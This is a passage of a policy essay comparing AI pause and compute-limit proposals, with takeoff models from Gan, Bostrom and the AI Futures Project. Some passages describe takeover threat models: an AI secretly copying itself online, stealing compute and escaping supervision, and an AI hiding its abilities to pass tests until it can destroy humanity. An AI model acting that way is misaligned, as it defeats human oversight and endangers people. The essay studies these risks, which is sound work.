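Plan A would also build up a stock of unused algorithms. Companies may research new ones as long as they publish them, and an international consortium decides which are too dangerous to use. Forethought points out that anybody who abandoned the deal could start using the banned techniques almost at once. They wouldn't have to build anything, or steal anything, since the techniques are public.

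The number of such techniques that accumulate depends on whether compulsory publication discourages research as much as its proponents hope. A commenter in the AI Futures Project's discussion doubts it would, because researchers have freely shared most of the advances AI depends on, including the design behind today's language models.

The number of projects that could cheat would also grow. The deal is meant to let companies and countries catch up with the leaders, to prevent a monopoly on advanced AI. According to Forethought's summary of the scenario, the American share of compute falls from 80% before the deal to 35% in 2040, while China's rises from 8% to 20% and the rest of the world's from 12% to 45%. Any project with enough compute for a fast explosion might start one secretly, and it could have superintelligence within a week. Governments that feared this would be tempted to go first.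 The accumulated compute would thus make an explosion faster and the deal more likely to fail.

Forethought also worries that if a race resumed, China would be much closer to the United States in both chips and algorithms. It considers this objection to Plan A far from decisive, because it expects the plan to reduce the risk of an AI takeover by more than it increases the risk of Chinese dominance.

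### Destroying the compute

Plan A's safeguard is "mutually assured compute destruction". The United States would put its new data centres in a country such as Mongolia, within China's reach, and China would put its own in a country such as Canada. The new chips would also need regular permission from the rival government to keep working. If the deal collapsed, each side could switch off or destroy what the other had built since the deal began, and both would return to roughly the compute they started with.

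Forethought doubts that governments could detect a violation and respond in time. If an explosion takes two weeks, a few days of uncertainty use up much of that time, and the violator might save its models and algorithms before losing its chips.

Forethought's biggest doubt is whether governments would actually destroy another country's data centres to enforce the deal. Fear of retaliation discourages nuclear first strikes, but here it would discourage enforcement, because the enforcing country would lose its own data centres in return. It would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, which could otherwise replace the lost data centres quickly and would by then make up most of the physical economy. As a possible fix, Forethought suggests handing the decision to highly reliable AI systems that could act without human approval.

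Kokotajlo agrees that the cost would be enormous, but he sees this as a virtue because he thinks governments should be able to threaten one another's data centres only over something they fear more than economic ruin, not over a tariff. If nobody is frightened enough to act, he argues, other countries presumably consider the risk modest, and by then everyone has had several more years to study the problem than they would have had without a deal. He admits that those countries might be wrong. His greatest concern about the plan is that regulators will approve something dangerous.

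This reply is weaker for 2040 than for 2033. As AI takes over more of the economy, enforcement becomes more expensive, so governments will tolerate more danger before enforcing. The potential explosion also gets faster over those years. The threat to destroy compute is therefore likely to be least credible when the most compute has accumulated.

### Freezing hardware instead

The alternative is to ban new chip factories and data centres and let software advance slowly. If a deal like this broke down, developers could start building again, but that takes a long time, as Kokotajlo explained to Rodriguez. Under Plan A, the chips would already be running.

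Some potential for a faster explosion would remain, because more efficient software lets the same chips run more AI researchers. In this respect, a threefold gain in efficiency is like having three times as many chips. On the fivefold rule, that gain would make an explosion about twice as fast, compared with 25 times as fast under Plan A in 2033. This advantage over Plan A disappears if software advances quickly.

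A hardware freeze would also make AI development less safe in some ways. Forethought concedes that gaining capability from more chips is probably safer than gaining it from new algorithms. Developers with plenty of compute can use large models that reason in readable text, while those without it have more reason to adopt "neuralese", in which a model reasons in internal numbers that people can't read. Kokotajlo adds that the techniques that kept older systems in check may fail on entirely new designs, while larger versions of a familiar design are only slightly riskier.

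Spare compute can also be used to make AI safer. Suppose a safe training method needed ten times as much compute as a dangerous one. At Plan A's rate of growth in the early 2030s, the extra compute would be available after about 17 months. With hardware frozen, developers using the safe method would have to work at a tenth of the speed. Forethought answers that people will eventually have to learn to align neuralese systems, unless they want to leave a dangerous technique unused forever.

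Algorithms are also much easier to steal than data centres. The AI Futures Project gives this as one of its main reasons for relying on compute. It imagines a secret project with the equivalent of 500,000 H100s (a standard Nvidia AI chip) at a time when the world has 200 million and uses about half of them for AI research. The project would have about one two-hundredth of the compute that everyone else uses for research. It would make slow progress, but could go faster if it copied a steady supply of better algorithms. Forethought suggests improving security and favouring algorithms that work only at large scale or run well only on specialised chips.

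Under the fivefold rule, the secret project would need about 41 years to do a year of the open projects' work without outside help. Under the square-root rule it would need 14 years, and if ten times the compute only doubled the speed, it would need 5. So the more speed depends on compute, the less danger small secret projects pose to Plan A, while the danger from the plan's own chips grows. Anyone who rejects the dry tinder argument because they think compute matters less has more reason to worry about cheats with very little compute. Kokotajlo similarly argues that if a small hidden cluster could reach superintelligence in two years, the largest data centres could probably do it in a few months.

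A sudden advance that needs little compute would invalidate all these estimates. A commenter on *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* thinks this is unlikely, because radically better designs that need far less compute than frontier systems have been rare, and asks why Plan A would make them more common.

Carlsmith's point that algorithmic research is harder to monitor than chips also counts against a hardware freeze. A reader of Forethought's essay worries that someone will invent a system that learns from far less data, and that presidents will argue about which research to permit. A commenter in the AI Futures Project's discussion expects governments to slow algorithmic progress by at most a factor of two, and would prefer that they control hardware.

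These objections apply to Plan A at least as strongly, because it also has to restrain software, and more tightly. If that restraint fails, the new algorithm runs on a hundred or even ten thousand times as much compute under Plan A as it would if hardware had been frozen at 2030 levels.

The same commenter would go further and destroy a large share of existing AI chips, along with the factories and the machines that supply them. The commenter estimates that rebuilding the industry and training advanced AI again would take 10 to 20 years, which would give governments time to repair a broken deal. A defender of Plan A replies that this might be as good or better, but that a secret project with 100,000 chips would be much more powerful in a world that had given up its own chips. Destroying the chips would also mean doing without the expert-level AIs that Plan A relies on to solve alignment.

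### Starting with the choice that is easier to undo

Forethought recommends starting with whichever freeze is easier to abandon, because nobody yet knows whether governments could verify a deal quickly, find every secret project or align systems that think in neuralese. If governments freeze chips first and software progress proves too dangerous, they can build more data centres, although this takes a while. If they freeze software first and verification fails, they have to destroy enormously valuable chips. Forethought takes Nvidia's successful lobbying against American export controls on its chips as a preview of how hard companies would resist this.

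Kokotajlo also appeals to reversibility but reaches the opposite conclusion, because a country can destroy a data centre but can't uninvent an algorithm. Although chips are physically easier to get rid of than algorithms, they are politically harder. The choice between the two plans therefore depends largely on whether governments would destroy the chips when the time came, and Plan A's safeguard depends on this too. Switching from software progress to hardware progress later would not return the world to where it began, since the new chips would accumulate alongside better algorithms.

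The two sides are not far apart. Kokotajlo calls the hardware freeze "a very reasonable alternative plan" and says he would be very happy with it. The AI Futures Project counts a similar proposal among about five plans that are competitive with its own. That proposal's author thinks it could gain 15 to 30 years in many cases. Forethought is sympathetic to Plan A and isn't sure which approach is safer, but leans towards starting with software.

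### When the objection matters

How much the accumulated chips matter depends on what would happen without a deal. Forethought concedes that if an intelligence explosion is already 99% likely to cause human extinction, making it 100 times faster can't make things much worse. The objection is much more serious for someone who thinks that the risk of extinction is 10% and that a compute shortage would prevent an explosion if there were no deal, because Plan A's chips could then cause an explosion that would never otherwise have happened.

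Suppose a deal leaves roughly a 5% risk of catastrophe if it lasts and a 90% risk if it collapses. Someone who puts the risk without a deal at 10% should want Plan A only if it has at least a 94% chance of lasting. Someone who puts that risk at 60% should want it if it has about a 35% chance of lasting. For someone who puts the risk at 99%, just over a 1% chance is enough, even if collapse would make catastrophe certain.

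Kokotajlo thinks people are more likely than not to lose control of AI on the present course, and he sees roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe even under Plan A. His views are therefore closest to the middle case, where accepting a large overhang makes sense, but only if the deal has a better than one in three chance of lasting.

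## Early limits, late limits and how they end

A two-year limit on AI development could start years before takeoff or in the middle of it. Altman's 2023 argument for moving quickly depends on this difference, because he would accept less time before takeoff to get more time during it.

### Trading time now for time later

*Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* concedes that if takeoff were going to be slow in any case, a long wait beforehand would be better than a short one. But it argues that a longer wait makes a slow takeoff less likely, both because the overhang grows and because coordination may become harder. In 2023 there were only a few frontier laboratories, all of them Western, and most openly supported safety work. Their need for compute also made them easy to identify. If the dangerous moment came soon, these companies might agree to slow down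 together. Later there might be many more developers, some of them Chinese and some less cautious.

This position is against early limits that leave spare compute for later, but it allows limits near the end. In 2023 Altman, Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, suggested that developers could agree to limit how much frontier capability grows each year.

Whether a pause is worthwhile depends on how much time it loses later and how useful that time would have been. One commenter guesses, as Christiano does, that a pause now loses about half its length later, assuming that better algorithms matter about as much as better hardware. Another thinks that a month during takeoff is worth ten earlier months for alignment research. If both guesses are right, a six-month pause does more harm than good, because it gains six ordinary months and loses three months of takeoff, which are worth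 thirty ordinary ones.

### How much compute takeoff needs

Gloor (2023), in *Why I’m in favor of immediate action in compute governance*, replies that moving fast now may not make takeoff slower. Training compute is growing quickly because developers spend more on each run and chips keep improving. Once a run costs as much as anybody is willing to pay, compute can grow only about as fast as chips get cheaper. If transformative AI (AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did) arrives after that point, moving fast now makes takeoff slower, because developers can't increase their spending further. But if it arrives during the present build-up, developers will have plenty of room to spend more whatever happens now, and moving fast mostly brings takeoff forward.

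An example with invented numbers suggests that the argument for moving now works only in a narrow range of cases. Suppose developers triple their spending on the largest training run every year until it reaches 100 times today's level, while the computing power that a dollar buys doubles every two and a half years. Spending levels off after 4.2 years, when the largest runs use about 320 times today's compute. If spending is frozen for two years and otherwise grows at the same rate, it levels off after 6.2 years, when the largest runs use about 560 times today's compute.

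The freeze moves takeoff from a period of slow compute growth into one of rapid growth only if takeoff needs between 320 and 560 times today's compute. A longer freeze would widen this range. If takeoff needs only 100 times today's compute, it begins while spending is still climbing, with or without the freeze. If it needs 1,000 times, it begins in year 8.3, after spending has levelled off, with or without the freeze.

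Gloor also thinks that slowing down too late is a worse mistake than slowing down too early. If dangerous AI is more than a decade away, it hardly matters if somebody evades the rules in the meantime, whereas a limit that comes too late may be useless. Developers also can't wait for the critical period and then stay in it, because algorithms keep improving even under a perfect cap on compute. Some of the extra time therefore has to come from slowing down earlier, although better algorithms also add to the overhang behind an early cap.

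### What a pause does to the speed of takeoff

Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, sets out a model of takeoff from which one can calculate the effect of a pause. Its equation for progress is:

dF/dt = φ(F) × (xK)<sup>ε</sup>

- F is capability, on a scale from 0, when AI fully automates software engineering, to 1, when AI dominates top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.
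- dF/dt is how fast capability rises per month.
- K is the laboratory's total compute, and x is the share of it that goes to research on capability.
- ε (epsilon) is how strongly research speed responds to compute. Gan sets it at one half, so speed rises with the square root of compute, and four times the compute doubles it.
- φ(F) (phi) is how much a model of capability F speeds up research. It rises tenfold between 0 and 1.

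Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months and that an uninterrupted takeoff, with half of all compute going to capability research, takes 18 months. Compute grows eightfold in that time, which makes research about 2.8 times faster. Better models speed up research another tenfold, so progress is 28 times faster at the end than at the beginning. As a result, the second half of the scale takes only the last three months.

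Dividing both sides of the equation by φ(F) puts the capability terms on one side and the compute terms on the other, so going from 0 to 1 always takes the same total research effort. Effort per month is the square root of research compute, and it doubles every year. Ignoring a constant factor, the total effort available between two dates is 2<sup>t/12</sup> at the later date minus 2<sup>t/12</sup> at the earlier one, with t in months. An uninterrupted takeoff uses 2<sup>18/12</sup> − 1, or about 1.83 units.

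Suppose the laboratory stops capability research for the first 12 months while its compute keeps growing, and then puts half its compute back into research. Compute is at 2<sup>12/12</sup>, or 2, when research resumes and has to reach 3.83, which it does at month 23.2. Takeoff therefore lasts 11.2 months instead of 18. After a 24-month pause, compute starts at 4 and reaches the required 5.83 at month 30.5, so takeoff lasts 6.5 months. The table extends these calculations from Gan's equation.

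| Pause just before takeoff | Length of takeoff (months) | Month in which it ends | Months spent on the second half of the scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18 | 18 | 2.9 |
| 12 months | 11.2 | 23.2 | 2.1 |
| 24 months | 6.5 | 30.5 | 1.4 |
| 36 months | 3.6 | 39.6 | 0.8 |

The delayed path is steeper because the laboratory resumes with more compute. After a 12-month pause it has four times as much, so it moves through the bottom of the scale twice as fast as it would have without the pause. It reaches the top only 5.2 months late, with 5.2 months' extra growth in compute, so its speed there is only about 1.35 times what it would have been.

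A laboratory that pauses never overtakes an identical one that didn't, however fast it progresses after the restart. On any date after the restart, both have the same compute, but the one that kept going has better models to help with its research, so it progresses faster. The delayed laboratory reaches each milestone later, though it is progressing faster at that point than the other laboratory was. It follows from the equation that a year's pause leaves the laboratory about five months behind, whereas the amount of catch-up in the earlier sixteenfold example was an assumption.

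Gan stresses that the model's inputs are judgments, not measurements. The 18-month figure comes from the AI Futures Project, whose published forecasts for this stretch have medians of 9 to 18 months but 90th percentiles of 3.6 to 15.5 years. If an uninterrupted takeoff lasts 36 months, a 12-month pause shortens it to 26 months and delays its end by only two months. The results also depend on the assumption that research speed rises with the square root of compute. If it rose in direct proportion to compute, the same pause would cut an 18-month takeoff to 8.8 months, and if it rose with the fourth root, to 13.6 months.

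The most questionable assumption is that the laboratory keeps adding chips at the usual rate while it isn't allowed to do capability research. Critics of the overhang argument doubt this. If compute doubled during the one-year pause instead of quadrupling, takeoff would last 14.4 months. If compute didn't grow at all, takeoff would last 18 months, the same as with no pause.

### Pausing halfway through

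If the laboratory instead pauses for a year at the middle of the scale, which it reaches at month 15.1, takeoff ends at month 28.6 by the same equation. This delay of 10.6 months is about twice the delay from pausing at the start, because less research remains in which to make up lost time. But once the pause ends, the second half of the scale takes only 1.5 months, compared with 2.1 after the early pause.

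Whether a steeper final stretch is more dangerous depends on where the danger comes from. Gan distinguishes the danger of having a model of a given capability in the world, which accumulates every month, from the danger of each step to a stronger model, which is fixed per unit of capability gained, however quickly the laboratory takes the step. Gan uses the AI Futures Project's figure of a 75% chance of catastrophe during a full-speed takeoff, and assigns three quarters of the danger to the second half of the scale. Gan also cites much lower estimates from others: a 25% chance of an AI takeover by 2100 from the forecasting group Samotsvety, and medians of 5–10% in surveys of AI researchers.

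To isolate the effect of speed, Gan models a 12-month pause at the start, assuming that safety research achieves nothing. Waiting adds 0.0282 to the cumulative hazard, a running total of monthly danger on which 1.386 corresponds to the 75% chance of catastrophe. The faster takeoff afterwards subtracts 0.201, because the laboratory spends less time with each dangerous model. The pause in Gan's model therefore lowers the chance of catastrophe to about 70% by making takeoff faster.

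This is the reverse of the usual worry about overhang, and it assumes that a step is no more dangerous when a laboratory takes it quickly. Gan acknowledges that faster catch-up could add risk if danger rose more than proportionally with speed. It wouldn't have to rise much more. If the monthly danger from steps rose with the square of speed, and a full-speed takeoff was as dangerous as before, the pause would add about 0.29 to the hazard from steps and the overall chance of catastrophe would rise to about 78%. People who fear a jump because safety tests, laws and the public can't keep up should expect something like this.

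A late pause also means waiting with a more dangerous model. If safety research achieves nothing, a 12-month pause that starts after month 12.8 raises the risk even under Gan's original assumption about steps.

Useful safety research affects the risk of catastrophe far more than speed does. Gan assumes that each month of this research, at the usual level of effort, removes 8.3% of all later hazard. This rate matches the AI Futures Project's guess that strict regulation could cut the risk to about 40%, which Gan treats as equivalent to a year's pause. At that rate, a 12-month pause at the start, with the freed compute used for safety research and followed by a slow restart, cuts the chance of catastrophe to 15%, and no later start gives a lower chance.

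Delaying a pause lowers risk only if stronger models make safety research much more productive and much of the early knowledge becomes obsolete. If productivity triples over takeoff and half of the knowledge is lost, the best time to pause is month 9.2, but the risk is only about three percentage points lower than with an immediate pause.

### The case for pausing at the end

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, gives nearly the opposite advice. His slogan is "swift to harbor, slow to berth", by which he means moving quickly until artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists and then, if necessary, pausing briefly before deploying it fully.

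Bostrom considers only the interests of people alive today. In his basic model, they have an average of 40 years left without superintelligence and 1,400 with it, because medicine could then reverse ageing. Safety research makes a later launch less risky, but people die in the meantime. Suppose an immediate launch had a 50% chance of killing everyone, and safety research reduced that risk by 20% a year. By Bostrom's formula, the best delay would be about seven years. If research reduced the risk by 90% a year, the best delay would be less than two years. If it reduced the risk by only 1% a year, an immediate launch would be best because waiting would gain so little.

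Bostrom's case for a late pause depends on dropping the unrealistic assumption that safety research progresses at a steady rate. Before AGI exists, researchers must study weaker systems and guess which findings will carry over. Once it exists, they can test the actual system and use it to help with the research. He expects very rapid progress for a few weeks or months, then about a year of fast progress, then slower gains. In many of his scenarios, the best pause therefore lasts between a few months and a few years. In some, it is worth speeding up AI development beforehand to reach the productive period sooner.

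Bostrom and Gan disagree largely about whether developers can safely hold a finished system that they haven't deployed. In Bostrom's models, the AI causes a catastrophe only when somebody launches it, so studying it beforehand adds no such danger, although he also considers what happens if near-AGI systems raise death rates in other ways. In Gan's, a laboratory that reached the end of takeoff at full speed and then stopped would face a more than 40% chance of catastrophe in the first month. That figure reflects Gan's very pessimistic starting point, but a late pause clearly depends on containing the system in a way that an early pause doesn't.

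Bostrom's focus on people alive today also favours moving quickly. He notes that from an impersonal point of view, which includes possible future generations, even very long delays could be worthwhile if they reduced the risk of extinction.

### How a pause could backfire

Bostrom lists 14 ways in which a pause, or the campaign for one, could backfire. One that applies specifically to early limits is that if a pause comes too soon, people may decide it was pointless and refuse to pause later, when it would help. Another is overhang. In an extreme version, the pause lasts until dangerous AI can run on consumer hardware, where nobody can govern it.

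During a pause, AI development may move underground, to less scrupulous companies and countries, or into military programmes that are exempt from the rules. Countries that sign an international agreement may cheat, or accuse one another of cheating. Bad rules may add paperwork without improving safety. Effective enforcement may require a system of control that pushes the world towards totalitarianism. A pause might also cause a recession, or leave people exposed for longer to dangers that better AI could reduce.

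Campaigning for a pause has risks even if no pause follows. It could discredit those who gave the warning if nothing goes wrong, intensify competition between countries, drive some supporters to extremism, or unite AI companies against safety researchers. If a pause does follow, it could also become a permanent ban.

Bostrom doesn't estimate how likely these dangers are, and they can't all happen together, since a pause that becomes permanent never releases its overhang. The list is most useful for comparing types of pause. Bostrom is least worried about a leading developer using up its own lead, because that pause ends automatically when a competitor catches up, but he puts current leads at only a few months. Government moratoriums can last longer, and tightly enforced international ones longer still, with a greater risk that they never end.

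### Agreements that weaken with time

Long pauses need rivals to cooperate, and *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan's companion paper, argues that this gets harder as compute accumulates. It models two countries, one six months behind the other. Six months is the midpoint of the AI Futures Project's estimate that the leading country is four to eight months ahead. A lead that short suggests that the small group of Western laboratories in Altman's argument is no longer alone at the frontier.

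If the leader stops and the follower doesn't, the follower needs 12 months to catch up rather than six, because about 81% of its initial progress comes from ideas that spread from the leader, and it has less to copy as the gap closes. If both stop, the gap in capability stays the same but their compute keeps growing. A follower that starts cheating after a year would reach the leader's frozen level in 8.61 months, and one that starts after two years would need 5.74. An inspection system that takes ten months to expose cheating would therefore catch a follower in time if it cheated from the start, but not if it waited a year.

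More intensive monitoring can make up for the shorter warning, but eventually it costs more than the countries gain by cooperating. In Gan's example, this happens in month 18.9. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to month 31.8, and doubling it rules the agreement out from the start. If both countries commit to the same amount of safety research and can verify it, the agreement lasts until month 25.5.

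Plan A's pause would last five years, but compute would grow much more slowly under it than in Gan's model. At 0.2 orders of magnitude a year, the middle of Plan A's range for those years, compute would grow as much in five years as it would in about 20 months at Gan's rate. A cheat would also gain less new compute while catching up. So five years might be only slightly too long, or not too long at all. The pause would look much worse if chip production didn't slow as planned.

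Gan's dates rest on invented values for what each country gains and loses, and on the assumption that overtaking the leader's frozen level is decisive in itself, which it may not be. If the follower cheats from the beginning of a 36-month pause and the leader doesn't react until the pause ends, the follower gets ahead for a while, but the leader still finishes takeoff first, at month 39.6. Once the follower is in front, it has nobody left to copy, and its own research is much slower. A weakening agreement matters most if a country can use a temporary lead to do something irreversible.

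### Sudden and gradual lifting

The surest way to avoid a steep restart is to keep part of the limit in place. After a 12-month pause, Gan's laboratory has four times as much compute as before, so an eighth of its compute now equals the half it would originally have used for capability research. If the laboratory uses only that eighth for capability research, takeoff follows the original 18-month path exactly a year late. The rest can serve customers or go to safety research.

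If safety research is as productive as Gan supposes, the pause with this slow restart leaves the 15% chance of catastrophe mentioned above. A nearly identical pause that starts six weeks later and ends with an immediate return to half of all compute leaves a 20% chance. Most of the benefit comes from the safety work done during the pause, but how the pause ends also affects the risk.

Another option is to loosen the limit in stages. In an earlier example, a government lifted a cap over two years, which made growth in compute much smoother. Further calculations from Gan's equation show that growth in capability doesn't necessarily become smoother too.

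| Share of compute for capability research after a 12-month pause | Month in which takeoff ends | Months spent on the second half of the scale |
|---|---|---|
| One half immediately | 23.2 | 2.1 |
| One eighth for six months, one quarter for six months, then one half | 26.4 | 1.7 |
| One quarter throughout | 26.4 | 2.5 |
| One eighth throughout | 30 | 2.9 |

Lifting the limit in stages ends takeoff about three months later than lifting it suddenly, but the second half of the scale passes even faster, because by then the restrictions have gone and the laboratory has had three more months to accumulate compute. A fixed share of one quarter ends takeoff in the same month as the staged lift and leaves more time for the last part. If most of the danger comes near the end, a gradual lift helps only if it is still incomplete by then. But a fixed share would be difficult to enforce for so long, because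 regulators would have to distinguish safety research from capability research.

A regulator could also ease a limit according to danger rather than on fixed dates. Under one of Gan's rules, the laboratory may advance only as fast as it can without exceeding a monthly ceiling on hazard. This delays development by 12 months if safety research is as productive as Gan assumes, 25 months if it is half as productive, and 52 months if it is a quarter as productive. In the last case, the rule makes a catastrophe about 20 percentage points more likely than at full speed, because the laboratory spends so long with dangerous models. The delay would also far outlast Gan's example agreement, which holds for 19 months, so a limit designed to end only when it was safe might end suddenly when one side abandoned it.

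## Limits on what an AI can reach

An access limit restricts how a system can use its abilities without reducing them. Lifting the limit can therefore cause a jump in AI's effects without a jump in its abilities. There are four main kinds of access limit. A developer can keep a system away from networks and tools, or decline to release it to the public. A government can refuse AI legal permission to work in an industry. A system may also lack a laboratory or factory in which to test or build things.

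All four restrict control, which Hendrik Luuk of the drug company Pfizer defines in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* as the set of actions an AI can carry out with its permissions, tools, physical access and official authorisation. Luuk expresses an AI's competence in the world as IKC + KC + C, where I, K and C are scores from 0 to 1 for intelligence, knowledge and control. The three terms stand for making discoveries, following known procedures, and simply having power over something.

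The sum equals C × (1 + K + IK), so control multiplies everything else. Suppose knowledge (K) is 0.8 and control (C) is 0.1. If intelligence (I) rises from 0.2 to 0.8, competence rises only from 0.20 to 0.24. If control then rises to 1, competence jumps to 2.44. Luuk offers the formula as a way of keeping track of the three factors, not as a measured law, and it gives intelligence little weight: even with complete knowledge, going from no intelligence to the maximum raises competence by only half. But the example illustrates how an AI's ability could grow almost unnoticed while its access is limited.

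A limit on what an AI can reach could lead to a jump because the system gains new information when somebody connects it, because people have adapted to AI weaker than what already exists, or because rules suppress AI's economic effects until a system can get round them. Three cases help to separate these possibilities: a model trained on a copy of the internet but kept offline, a model that only its developer uses, and a model that could practise medicine but has no licence.

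### Connecting a system to new information

Content overhang is stored information that a system could learn from quickly if it had access. The idea comes from Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. A commenter in *Superintelligence 6 intelligence explosion kinetics*, an online reading group's discussion of the book, paraphrases Bostrom as arguing that an AI with human-level intelligence that could read extremely fast would learn a great deal very quickly once somebody gave it access to the internet.

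The commenter then asks why such a system wouldn't have read most of the internet already, while it was less intelligent. Developers use any easy source of improvement they can find, so it would be surprising if they hadn't used this one. Another reader suggests that weaker systems might be unable to read at all until someone found the right method. In that case, the jump would come from the new method, and one would still have to explain why it worked so suddenly.

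Language models have mostly borne out the gradualist reply, since developers trained them on vast amounts of text long before the models could match human experts. Sarma and colleagues cite estimates that, sometime between 2026 and 2032, language models will have used up the available high-quality public text written by people. That would leave little public text for a content overhang.

The reply depends, however, on developers being free to use information as soon as it becomes useful, and an access limit may stop them. If a law kept AI away from hospital records for ten years and then allowed access to all of them, a system could gain a lot at once, but it still might not become a good doctor in a week. Another member of the reading group points out that people learn a profession largely through practice and setbacks, not just by reading.

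The offline model would gain much less from reading. Suppose useful public text grows by 10% a year and the model's copy of the internet is a year old. The copy contains about 91% of what is now online, so connecting the model would add about a tenth to the text it can draw on, making it better informed but hardly a different kind of system.

Being able to act online could matter more. In an online debate, Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) disagreed about whether weaker systems would give warning of a much stronger one. Yudkowsky sketched a scenario in which an AI builds a hidden copy of itself elsewhere on the internet, steals computing power, and runs experiments until it becomes superintelligent. Network access leads to this jump in ability indirectly, by giving the AI more compute and freedom from supervision.

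One member of the reading group thinks that the resources an AI could earn or steal would transform a project run by nine men in a basement, but not one with a government's budget. If research speed rises with the square root of compute, as Gan assumes, stealing a tenth as much compute as the developer already has would speed up research by only about 5%. The AI would probably gain more from escaping supervision than from the extra compute.

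When somebody connects an offline model to the internet, its ability is likely to rise only slightly, but its effects could jump. The size of the jump depends mostly on how much the model has improved since its developer last put a version online. If earlier versions had been online, the same effects would have arrived in smaller steps.

### Adapting to weaker systems than exist

Even without any rule, a developer's internal models are ahead of its public ones, because the developer needs time to test a model and turn it into a product. A constant delay doesn't cause a jump if progress is steady, since the public sees the same progress as the developer, only later. But when progress speeds up, the same delay hides more progress from the public.

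If a developer releases each model three months after finishing it and ability doubles every six months, the best internal model is about 1.4 times as capable as the best public one. If research feedback shortens the doubling time to one month, the internal model is eight times as capable. A delay that makes little difference today could therefore conceal a large part of takeoff.

Sarma and colleagues note that some people are particularly worried about fast progress inside laboratories combined with slow use outside them, because outsiders would see little until a developer released something. The most informative evidence, such as productivity figures and records of who or what wrote the code, belongs to the companies. Sarma and colleagues suggest that companies share it with regulators or independent evaluators, perhaps through a trusted consortium. Governments could then prepare for a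 model before the public had it. The gap between internal progress and public use would remain, but it would be less dangerous.

Yudkowsky expects the decisive system to be a research prototype far ahead of anything on the market. Christiano replies that if it is worth paying to train an AI that could take over the world, it was almost certainly worth paying half as much six months earlier for one that could merely transform it, since the developer would have earned enormous profits in the meantime. This is a good reason to expect developers to release intermediate models, but a weaker one if a rule forbids selling them. Christiano himself expects usefulness to rise smoothly, but in steps whose size depends on when companies choose to release models.

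The harm from the gap also depends on what people would do with an earlier warning. Yudkowsky doubts that they would do much. He points out that during the Covid pandemic, regulators kept working slowly, and rich countries didn't hurry to build more vaccine factories once they had most of the doses they needed. If society would hardly have adapted to a model it could see, hiding the model does less harm than the argument about adaptation implies.

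People may not see everything a released model can do. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a summary of the debate, gives the example of an AI with an IQ of 200 that wants to destroy humanity but would need an IQ of 800 to build a weapon capable of it. If its IQ doubles every six months, its best strategy is to seem harmless for a year. Wider use would give people more chances to catch it, but an AI that was good enough at hiding might pass every test they devised.

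Withholding a model can also slow its improvement, since the developer misses revenue and user reports of where the model fails, as it would under a cap on training. Sarma and colleagues report two experiments that show how hard these failures are to guess. Consultants who used GPT-4 did better work on tasks within its range but substantially worse work on tasks outside it. In a trial by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, experienced programmers were 19% slower with the AI tools of early 2025, although they believed the tools had made them 20% faster. Neither experiment measured how quickly a model improves without users, but both suggest that a developer who relies on impressions would miss many failures.

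Keeping AI models secret can slow progress and still cause a sudden jump in what the public can use. Suppose ability grows by 60% a year when the public can use each version and 40% a year when it can't. After two years, a public model would be 2.56 times as capable as at the start, and a secret one 1.96 times. On the day the secret model was released, the ability of the public's best model would almost double.

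Releasing a model that only its developer has used doesn't make it more capable, apart from whatever it later gains from users. Release may sharply increase its effects on everyone else, but its effects inside the company began much earlier. If the developer uses the model for research, a ban on public release may do little to slow takeoff.

### Rules that only a very able system can get round

Yudkowsky argues that regulation could keep AI's economic effects small until just before a catastrophe. In much of the economy, getting permission is a bigger obstacle than thinking of something better. Researchers can design a vaccine in a day, but getting permission to sell it takes years. If approval takes three years, an AI that cuts the design time from a day to an hour shortens the whole process by less than 0.1%. Yudkowsky thinks permission is also the main obstacle in aircraft, medical technology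 and housing. Even flawless machine translation would do little for trade and migration, because language is only one of the barriers.

On this view, modest amounts of cleverness achieve almost nothing. Yudkowsky's example is digital money. Regulators had already made an early currency called e-gold illegal, and a version that was 10% better would have been illegal too. Bitcoin got past regulators by holding them off long enough to become enormous. Similarly, an AI would have little effect on economic growth until it was capable enough to ignore the rules altogether, and by then it could do harm without anybody's approval. Yudkowsky imagines that the company responsible could also have used the technology to build a true self-driving car, but that the world would have ended a few years before regulators approved it.

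Christiano answers that AI could improve factories, solar panels, robots, semiconductors, mining equipment, power lines and everything that goes into data centres. He thinks some countries may refuse to build these things, but probably not all of them will. Yudkowsky replies that the whole developed world rejects open borders, and that regulators everywhere make the same mistakes.

The disagreement is partly about whether AI can overcome the obstacles in different industries and countries at the same level of ability. In the following invented example, AI ability doubles every year and there are six industries of equal size. Once AI is able enough to enter an industry, its effect there equals its ability.

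| Year | AI ability | Total effect if every industry requires an ability of 32 | Total effect if the six require 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 | Total effect if one is open and five require 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 0 | 12 | 4 |
| 3 | 8 | 0 | 32 | 8 |
| 4 | 16 | 0 | 80 | 16 |
| 5 | 32 | 192 | 192 | 192 |

AI ability never jumps in this example. When every industry has the same requirement, AI's effect rises from zero to 192 in the final year. When requirements vary across industries, the effect grows 2.4 times that year, slightly slower than in earlier years. With a single open industry, it still grows twelvefold. Christiano's reply therefore holds only if the obstacles vary widely or an open industry is large enough to outweigh the closed ones.

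Spending on AI since 2021 fits Christiano's expectations better than Yudkowsky's. In their debate, Christiano estimated annual spending on AI research and development at roughly $10 billion and expected it to rise rapidly. Yudkowsky thought this would happen mainly if AI found a way to make huge profits that bureaucracy couldn't effectively prohibit. By 2025, according to Sarma and colleagues, Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta were investing more than $300 billion a year in AI infrastructure. The two figures measure different things, and companies may invest partly because they fear falling behind, but regulation clearly hasn't kept investors away.

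Evidence on the wider economy fits Yudkowsky's argument better, but it fits other arguments equally well. Sarma and colleagues cite research from Denmark that found minimal effects of language models on the labour market up to early 2024. Regulation could explain this, but so could the time companies need to reorganise their work around a new technology, as factories did with electricity.

Even if Yudkowsky is right about regulation, lifting it wouldn't prevent the catastrophe he fears. He also expects AI's ability to rise abruptly, and he thinks a period of rapid economic growth beforehand wouldn't save anyone. In his argument, regulation mostly removes the warning that such growth would give. Regulation may also delay the dangerous system, because developers who can't sell their products have less to spend on the next model.

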